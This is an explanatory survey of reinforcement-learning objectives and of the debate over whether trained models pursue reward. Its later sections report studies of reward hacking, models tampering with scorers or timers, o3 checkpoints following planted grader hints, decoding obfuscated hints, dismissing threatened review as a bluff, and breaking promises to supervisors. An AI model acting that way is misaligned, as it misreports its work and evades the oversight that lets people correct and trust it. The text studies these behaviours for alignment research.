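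Korbak and colleagues note that their account does not yet explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during preference training. The formula for π* gives a similar relationship if rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best policy for a given β then has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) and an expected reward σ²/β higher than the reference model's, so the gain is σ√(2KL). But this relationship holds across the end points of training runs with different β, whereas the observed one holds within a single run.

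### Inference when the environment is random

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, applies the same idea to tasks with many steps. The objective is

E[ Σ ( rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where H is the entropy of the policy's choice in state sₜ. This is the KL penalty again, with a reference policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. It approaches the ordinary objective as α approaches 0. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q now includes future entropy. The policy that an entropy bonus produced for the two levers is one example.

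To derive this objective, Levine imagines that each step may or may not be "optimal", with a probability of e^r if rewards are never positive. He then asks which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal. In an environment without chance, the answer is exactly the policy that maximises reward plus entropy with α = 1. In a random environment, it comes from a different recursion:

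Q(s, a) = r + log E[ e^V(s′) ]

Suppose one action always gives a reward of −5. Another gives 0 with probability 1% and −100 otherwise, so its average reward is −99. Under the recursion, the second action has a value of about log 0.01 = −4.6, which is higher than −5. If everything went well, the agent probably took the second action and was lucky, but that isn't a good reason to choose it.

Levine explains that the calculation treats the agent as if it had some influence over chance. He corrects this by fixing the transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary. The recursion then uses the ordinary average of V(s′), and the second action is worth −99. Inference therefore gives a sensible policy only if the designer also specifies what the agent can control.

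The agent may not know the transition probabilities. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) defines reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system. It presents K-learning, a modification of Levine's framework, as a principled way to handle the statistical problem of not knowing the system.

### Asking for a high return

In return-conditioned prediction, a network learns from records of past behaviour to predict the action from the state and the return that followed. An operator then supplies the current state and a high return, and the agent takes the predicted action. This procedure does not maximise a value. It assumes that actions which tended to come before a high return are good ways to get one. It therefore has the same problem with luck, since a high return may have followed an action by chance.

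With perfect predictions, Bayes' rule gives the resulting policy:

π(a | s, G = g) = π_data(a | s) P(G = g | s, a) / P(G = g | s)

Here G is the return and π_data is the policy that produced the records. In a deterministic environment, asking for the highest recorded return works because the same actions will produce it again.

Now suppose half the records come from a safe choice that always returns 3, and the other half come from a gamble that returns 8 with a probability of 10% and otherwise returns 0. If the operator asks for 8, the agent always gambles, because only gambles returned 8. Its expected return is then 0.8, and more data of the same kind would not help. Asking for 3 would work, but the operator has to compare the expected returns of the two choices to know that 3 is the right request.

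Luck is less of a problem when the return is either 1 or 0. Suppose the records contain equal numbers of pulls of the two levers that give a reward of 1 on 80% and 20% of pulls. An agent asked for a return of 1 chooses the better lever 80% of the time and earns an average of 0.68 per pull, while always choosing that lever would earn 0.8. Each time the agent collects new records and learns from them, its odds of choosing the better lever quadruple, so the probability rises from 80% to 94% and then to 98.5%. This is the same procedure as rejection sampling. Repetition does not help an agent asked for a return of 8, because the safe choice never produces that return.

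A designer can also replace each recorded return with an estimate of the average return for that state and action. The network then learns to choose actions that do well on average, but the method requires estimating those averages, as value-learning algorithms do.

### Objectives on where the agent goes

The expected return can be written as a sum over states and actions:

J(π) = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)

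Here d(s, a) is the share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. If there is a discount, later steps count less and J is rescaled to match. J is linear in d, so doubling the time spent on a state-action pair doubles its contribution. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) instead minimise a convex function f(d), which need not be linear. Minimising f(d) = −Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) is the same as maximising expected return. With other choices of f, the objective can be to imitate an expert's pattern of visits, obey limits like the taxi operator's, or explore as evenly as possible.

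Suppose a robot patrols a hub with two side rooms and always returns to the hub after visiting a side room. Its owner wants the visits to be as even as possible, measured by the entropy of the distribution over the three places. The robot has to spend half its time in the hub, so entropy is highest when it spends a quarter in each side room. Without memory, it can achieve this only by choosing a side room at random each time.

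No fixed reward makes choosing at random between A and B the only optimal behaviour. If one has a higher reward, the robot should always go there, and if the rewards are equal, always going to A is as good as choosing at random. Zahavy and colleagues state more generally that for any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, but for some functions f, every optimal policy involves randomness.

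One way to solve such problems is to change the reward as the agent learns. After each round of learning, a second algorithm calculates which changes to the visit pattern so far would improve f most, and sets the reward accordingly. For entropy, the reward for a state is −log d(s), apart from a constant, so rarely visited states give higher rewards. If the robot has been going to room A, the reward for room B rises, and vice versa. The robot may keep switching between rooms, but the average of its visit patterns converges to the best one. With suitable algorithms, the remaining gap after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

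This procedure can use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward is enough in that sense, as the paper's title states, but no single reward function expresses the goal.

### One run or the average of many

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, point out an ambiguity in these objectives. One can average the visits over many runs and then apply f, or apply f to each run and then average the results. For expected return, the order makes no difference because J is linear in d. For entropy it does. Suppose each of the robot's patrols consists of four steps: hub, side room, hub, side room. The entropies, in bits, are:

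| Policy | Entropy of the average distribution | Average entropy of one patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Toss a coin once and keep to that room | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Toss a coin at each visit to the hub | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Go to A, then B | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last three policies are equally good by the first measure, although the second never visits both rooms on the same patrol. The last policy is best by the second measure, but it requires the robot to remember where it has been.

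The right measure depends on what the owner wants. The town with one snowplough cares about the average distribution if it wants both districts to have an equal chance of getting the plough tonight, and about individual runs if it wants each district to get its share over the winter.

Mutti and colleagues argue that most research optimises the average distribution even though users often deploy a policy only once, for example to manage an investment. They compared the best policy for the average with the best policy for a single run in three tiny environments, where the goals were even exploration, avoiding risk and imitating an expert. In the exploration task, the best policy for a single run had memory and always visited the states evenly. The policy optimised for the average chose at random and sometimes visited them unevenly. It also did worse on single runs in the other two tasks.

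Mutti and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss when the score depends on n runs together. The limit shrinks as 1/√n, so the loss matters most for a single deployment. But optimising exactly for a single run takes a lot of computation, because the state has to record the whole history.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It describes an agent as a model that predicts its own future, and represents the agent's goals as a distribution p* over the outcomes it prefers. Korbak and colleagues count it among the frameworks that minimise a KL divergence from desired behaviour. If q is the distribution of outcomes that the agent expects under its policy, the quantity to minimise is

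KL(q ‖ p*) = −E[ log p*(o) ] − H(q)

If the reward for an outcome o is log p*(o), the first term is the negative expected reward. The second term favours varied outcomes. Suppose p* makes a warm room 90% likely and a cold one 10% likely, and a heating controller can produce any mixture of the two. The controller that minimises the divergence heats the room on 90% of days, while one that maximises expected reward heats it every day. The difference disappears as p* concentrates on the best outcome.

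Whether active inference differs from reward maximisation depends largely on what counts as a reward. If −log q(o) is added to the reward, the heating controller maximises an expected reward, but one that depends on the policy's own probabilities, like r′ in the KL-penalised objective. If rewards must be fixed in advance, the two theories differ, because the divergence isn't linear in the distribution of outcomes. Zahavy and colleagues include this kind of distribution matching among their convex objectives.

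Many versions of active inference also value information about hidden facts for its own sake. An agent that maximises reward will give up reward for information only if it expects to use that information. The two kinds of agent should therefore behave differently at the last step of a task, when the information can't improve any later decision. A reward maximiser might also seek such information if its designer rewarded it for learning, as in the experiments on intrinsic rewards, but the designer would have to fix that reward in advance too.

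### Events instead of rewards

Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, replace the reward with a list of events, called micro-objectives, and a rule for comparing their probabilities. Each micro-objective has a return of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The mean return is therefore the event's probability, which determines the return's whole distribution.

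They illustrate the idea with two investments. The first gains 10 with 90% probability and otherwise loses 10. The second gains 20 with 70% probability and otherwise loses 20. Both have an expected return of 8, but an investor who can't afford to lose more than 15 should prefer the first. The investor can treat the four results as events and rank any plan lower if its chance of losing 20 exceeds some threshold. A rule that instead adds up the events' probabilities, weighted by 10, −10, 20 and −20, gives the expected return.

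The rule can also leave some policies unranked, which would suit the judge who cannot compare justice with mercy. It can also favour randomness. For example, if an agent must go to one of two places and the rule multiplies the probabilities of going to each, choosing by a fair coin toss scores 0.25, while being certain to go to either one scores 0.

Li and Czarnecki show that a long enough list of events can reproduce any ordinary reward objective, though the list may be infinite. They leave a learning algorithm to later work. The designer also has to choose the events carefully, because their separate probabilities do not determine how often they occur together. If a collision and a brake failure each have a 1% chance, the two could always happen together or never do so. Including "both" as a separate event distinguishes these cases.

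### Preferences that go in a circle

All of these methods need someone to state a reward, a target distribution or a rule. Preference training starts from comparisons between pairs of answers. The usual reward model gives each answer a score and assumes that

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo rating system in chess. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work relies on a formula of this kind, and that such formulas rule out cyclic preferences.

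A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences violate the transitivity axiom, so no reward function can represent them, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

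Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model to predict the winner of each pair and then look for the policy

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

This formulation treats training as a game between two policies. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing policy alone. An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Always giving the same answer is not a solution, because one of the others would beat it two-thirds of the time.

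The approach no longer assumes that answers have scores, but it still assumes that winning more comparisons is what matters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits and the policy can always choose the highest-scoring answer, the game and the reward model give the same result. If the policy can't always choose that answer, the results can differ. Suppose one policy's answers always score 1, while another's score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has twice the expected score, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins only about 42% of comparisons with the first.

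Munos and colleagues also argue that the game's solution is less sensitive to small changes in the population. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of people, and the data compare every pair equally often, a reward model scores A highest, so the trained policy always gives A. If the second group is the one with 34%, the policy always gives B. The same change alters the game's solution only slightly, from giving A, B and C 34%, 32% and 34% of the time to giving them 34%, 34% and 32% of the time.

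A reward model's scores also depend on which pairs of answers are in the training data. In the example, A scores high if it is usually compared with B and low if it is usually compared with C. A model that predicts the winner of each pair largely avoids this problem, though it can still be inaccurate for pairs that are rare in its training data.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm looks for the solution by generating one answer from the current model and another from a mixture of the current and original models. The first answer's reward is the predicted probability that it beats the second, combined with a KL penalty, so the reward changes as the opponent changes. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and they prove that an idealised version of the algorithm converges to it.

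They tested the method on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. Summaries from the best version beat those from ordinary reward-model training in 60% of comparisons. They say this isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because the result also depends on the quality of the preference and reward models, and that they meant only to show the method can work. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a simpler method, where the model plays only against itself, may be unstable. It proposes a more stable version and also tests it on language models.

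People may not want a random mixture from an assistant. In the three-group example, everyone would get their favourite answer only a third of the time. If the prompt reveals which group a user belongs to, the model can do better by giving each group its own favourite. Preferences within each group are consistent, so an ordinary reward that depends on the user can represent them.

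## Whether trained systems pursue reward

People who say that a trained system "maximises reward" may mean that training selected for reward by strengthening behaviour that scored well. They may instead mean that the system's behaviour now earns a high reward, or that the system chooses actions because they lead to reward. In all three cases, "the system" means the finished network, not the learning algorithm or the designer.

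*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Training had selected for reward, and running right earned it as long as the coin stayed in its usual place, but the agent was pursuing neither the reward nor the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The experiment shows that training a system on a reward does not always make it pursue that reward. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have already been trained on text about rewards and graders before their reinforcement learning begins.

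### Turner's argument

The best-known argument against equating the three claims comes from the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a reward optimiser as a system that earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the completed task when it can have only one. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. A reward optimiser would press the button itself and leave the rubbish on the floor. The definition concerns only the robot's choices, so a robot can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

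Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents whose main goal is the reward signal itself. He also thinks that people misread reward functions as statements of how good each outcome is, and that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for strengthening some behaviours and weakening others. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

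Turner's argument starts from the update rule. In REINFORCE, the return only multiplies the change that would make each action more likely. If a robot was recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin when the reward arrived, the update makes it more likely to do so again. Nothing in the rule adds the idea of reward to the network. Turner thinks the most direct way for a robot to become a reward optimiser is if it already acts on predictions of reward and training strengthens that tendency.

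This is a fair account of the rule, but Turner had to weaken his original claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, because that is not true of policy gradients in general. Suppose a network chooses between two actions by adding up two internal signals, the first with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of 0. The second signal cannot have influenced the choice, but if it pointed towards the rewarded action, the gradient still raises its weight, because a higher weight would have made that action more likely. So a network that already computes a prediction of reward can start to use it, even if the prediction played no part in its earlier successes.

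Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that selecting for something does not in general produce agents that pursue it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward.

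Another objection appeals to theorems that guarantee an optimal policy. Turner answers that if such theorems applied to people, their learning would force them to become drug addicts. He is right that real agents can't explore as thoroughly as Q-learning's guarantee requires, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't settle whether trained systems pursue reward. A language model may know from its training data how to influence a grader without having discovered the method through exploration.

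Turner's last argument is that an agent with a developed goal would avoid pressing the button. A robot that cares about tidy rooms could foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying. One commenter objected that an agent able to predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward, and might pursue it. The agent's choice depends on what it already values, so the argument explains how a goal might survive but not which goal forms.

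The definition of reinforcement learning states the aim of training and is not evidence about the trained network. Some people nonetheless hold that a reinforcement learning agent maximises reward by definition, and Turner quotes a textbook and surveys that describe the agent's job this way. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that fewer people had made this mistake than Turner supposed.

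The dispute over how to read reward functions is partly about words. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote an earlier paper on the goals of trained systems, argued that one can call reward an objective and still accept everything Turner says about how it affects a network. Turner's reading fits cases like the worm-hunting bird, where the best reward differed from the designer's goal. But a designer can also use the same reward function to compare finished policies, and in that case it reflects which outcomes the designer prefers.

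### When the score and the task disagree

In his reply to Turner's essay, Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. The two policies score equally only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that a system trained on human feedback can almost always score slightly better by working out which answer people will rate highest.

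A small model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a network chooses between two answers using two internal signals. One has weight u and favours the answer that completes the task. The other has weight v and favours the answer that the grader will reward. When the signals conflict, the network sides with the grader with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(u − v))

If the signals never conflict during training, every update changes u and v by the same amount, so v − u keeps its initial value and training has no effect on how the network would act when they conflict. This is Turner's case of the red object. If the signals conflict in a share c of training examples, a REINFORCE step of size 1 raises v − u by an average of 2cq(1 − q), which is always positive.

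The table starts from a network that sides with the task in 95% of conflicts:

| Share of training examples with a conflict | Steps until it sides with the grader half the time | Steps until it sides with the grader 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | never |
| 1% | about 1,240 | about 2,480 |
| 5% | about 250 | about 500 |
| 20% | about 60 | about 120 |

So Turner and Christiano are each right about a different case, and which case applies depends on how often the grader is wrong and how long training lasts. But a network that follows the grader in this model need not have any concept of reward. If the grader overrates long answers, the second signal could be a prediction of the grader's score or a tendency to write at length. Both would earn the same reward until someone changed the grader.

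Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like algorithms, defended part of Turner's view. He thinks that if the reward and the completed task always occur together in an agent's first few successes, the agent might come to value either or both. If it values the task and is already capable enough to control its own experience, it can avoid situations that would change its goal. In the small model, it would keep c at zero. This argument is less relevant to a language model whose trainers choose every prompt.

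Selection for reward also happens outside the update rule. Researchers compare algorithms, settings and saved copies of a network, and usually keep whichever scores best. If a method that plans ahead earns more reward than PPO, they can switch to it, so a claim about policy gradients alone may not apply to what they build next. This selection makes it more plausible that reward has shaped the final system, but, as with evolution, it does not settle what that system pursues.

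### Planning and learned planning

Some systems do choose actions for their predicted reward. A simple one generates sixteen answers, scores them all with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, searches through possible games. At each simulated step it picks the move with the highest total of estimated value and exploration bonus. The estimates come partly from a value network and partly from playing simulated games to the end, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Turner says his prediction may depend on the algorithm, and he grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize control of its reward.

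AlphaGo's search optimises the result of simulated games, not an external reward. If someone reversed the scoring at a real match, the program would still play to win. A planner would evaluate tampering with the scorer only if its model of the world included the scorer.

A model-free algorithm can also train a network that does its own learning or planning. Suppose the two levers, which give a reward of 1 on 80% and 20% of pulls, have a 1% chance of swapping places after each pull. A network with no memory can average no more than 0.5 per pull in the long run. A network that remembers its recent pulls and rewards can work out when the levers have probably swapped. By Bayes' rule, it should change levers when a long run of rewards is followed by three unrewarded pulls in a row.

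If REINFORCE finds this rule and the trainers then freeze the parameters, the network will keep following the reward from one lever to the other. REINFORCE itself contains no model of the levers and no plan. So a trained network may optimise reward even if its training algorithm only strengthens and weakens behaviour. The reverse also happens, as when engineers train a network that takes little compute to run to copy a planner's choices, and get a set of habits that involve no planning.

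However, the lever network receives its rewards as inputs. A language model that does not observe its score could pursue reward only by using what it knows or infers about its grader.

### Reward hacking and motives

Reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its trainers score it, does not prove that language models pursue reward, though many people think it does. For example, a model may write code that returns the expected answers to a set of tests without solving the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit four kinds of loophole without being told to, sometimes while doing as well or better on ordinary measures of the task. Such results show that training selected for reward and that the behaviour earns it, which would be true whether or not the model acts for the sake of reward.

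Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could learn a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing the scoring process. Conversely, a model that pursues only a high score may behave well if it predicts that good behaviour will score highest.

In a later essay, Turner argues that the term "reward hacking" confuses two kinds of behaviour. A system may try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting its reward function, or it may find an unintended solution to the task as specified. In his view, nearly everything observed so far is of the second kind, which his 2022 essay was not about. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards editing its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

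He is also wary of what models write in their reasoning. "To get higher reward, I should do X" could express a wish for reward, but it could also be a loose way of talking about doing well, an imitation of texts about AI, or a plan to get reward as a means to some other goal.

Turner nevertheless considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. His earlier argument assumed that an agent would form other goals before it learned about reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser without instructions or examples that tell the model to maximise reward. A system would count against this prediction only if it chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the reward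 signal itself.

One answer is that his distinction is hard to apply. Suppose a model has to make a program run faster and instead alters the timer. It has found an unintended way to meet the specification, but it has also tampered with the process that computes its reward. Several stages lie between an action and a parameter update, including the test results, the score and the training program, and a system could aim at any of them. His prediction's condition about influencing the signal is also demanding. A model that always tried to please its grader, but only by writing answers the grader liked, would never meet it.

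Other critics say that Turner's restriction to model-free methods excludes the cases that matter, and that reward hacking happens because language models optimise reward. That could explain the hacking, but so could a narrow habit, and telling the two apart requires an experiment.

In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents in a July incident seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. This is evidence about the agents' motives, not about whether training selected for reward or how much reward they received, and agents could want to understand a scorer for several reasons.

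### Changing beliefs about the grader

A better test is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They trained copies of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as though certain claims were true. Putting the same claims in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognised them as a test.

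In one set of documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In another, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party rewards or prefers and never show a model acting on it, so the model can't just imitate them. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate when the users prefer them)

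A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The two preferences must conflict because, in an earlier version that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so following the grader could have been a way to please the user.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned versions of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

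Another experiment put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a programming task that it could complete only by using the tool. In each version of the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded:

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
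|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading the first set of documents as it had before reading any. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a larger effect. The model then kept its promise, even though the documents said that leadership wanted the task done. The same pattern appeared in a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

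Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average gap on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods these models had learned. Learning to cheat therefore seems to have produced a more general tendency to follow the grader, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

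This is the strongest evidence so far that some models act on beliefs about what earns reward. The same checkpoint switches between two coding styles, or between honesty and deception, according to what it has learned about a grader. A narrow habit could explain a hack, but could not easily explain this switching. The experiment still falls short of Turner's test, because the models chose between the grader's standards and someone else's, and none had to choose between a reward signal and a completed task with no reward.

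The changes during training are more trustworthy than the absolute gaps. The documents might make the grader's preferences more convincing than the users', but every checkpoint received the same documents, so this is less likely to explain a change between checkpoints. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method identified the right party on all four tests for the grader and leadership models, but on three tests the model trained to please users came out slightly in favour of the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. They also had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results. The upward trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks,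 and the checkpoints had not had the safety training that the released o3 received.

Evidence from inside networks supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30–32% of cases but aimed their final action at it in 39–42%, so reading the reasoning would miss some of this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing its Claude Fable 5 model's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Anthropic described the effects as mostly superficial, such as changes in style and presentation.

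### Reward as an end or a means

A model could follow its grader because it values approval for its own sake, or because approval helps it reach another goal, such as avoiding changes to its parameters. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes how hard it is to tell them apart. In one version of the test, the user asks for a random odd number, but a stray line of metadata suggests that the grader rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint followed such hints more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did, but not when the field was called a cost or a loss instead of a reward. The late checkpoint also decoded hints written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. It followed hints less often, but did not stop, when told that doing so would be misaligned or that a person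 would review its reasoning. In some cases it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

One commenter argued that a model with a secret long-term goal would not take such obvious bait, because doing so would give it away, and that the checkpoint probably wanted reward on the current task. The reply was that the checkpoint had received no safety training, so it had little reason to think that misbehaving would have bad consequences. It might also have predicted, correctly, that developers would not retrain a model heavily over a strange answer about odd numbers.

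*Redwood Research's Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is worth taking seriously because it is a simple goal that leads to high scores without unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. But the same argument applies to related goals, such as having influence after deployment. These goals can produce the same behaviour during training, because a high score serves all of them, but different behaviour when the score no longer matters. A model that wants approval for its own sake might still look for a grader to please, while one that wants approval only to avoid retraining would no longer have a reason to do what its grader rewarded.
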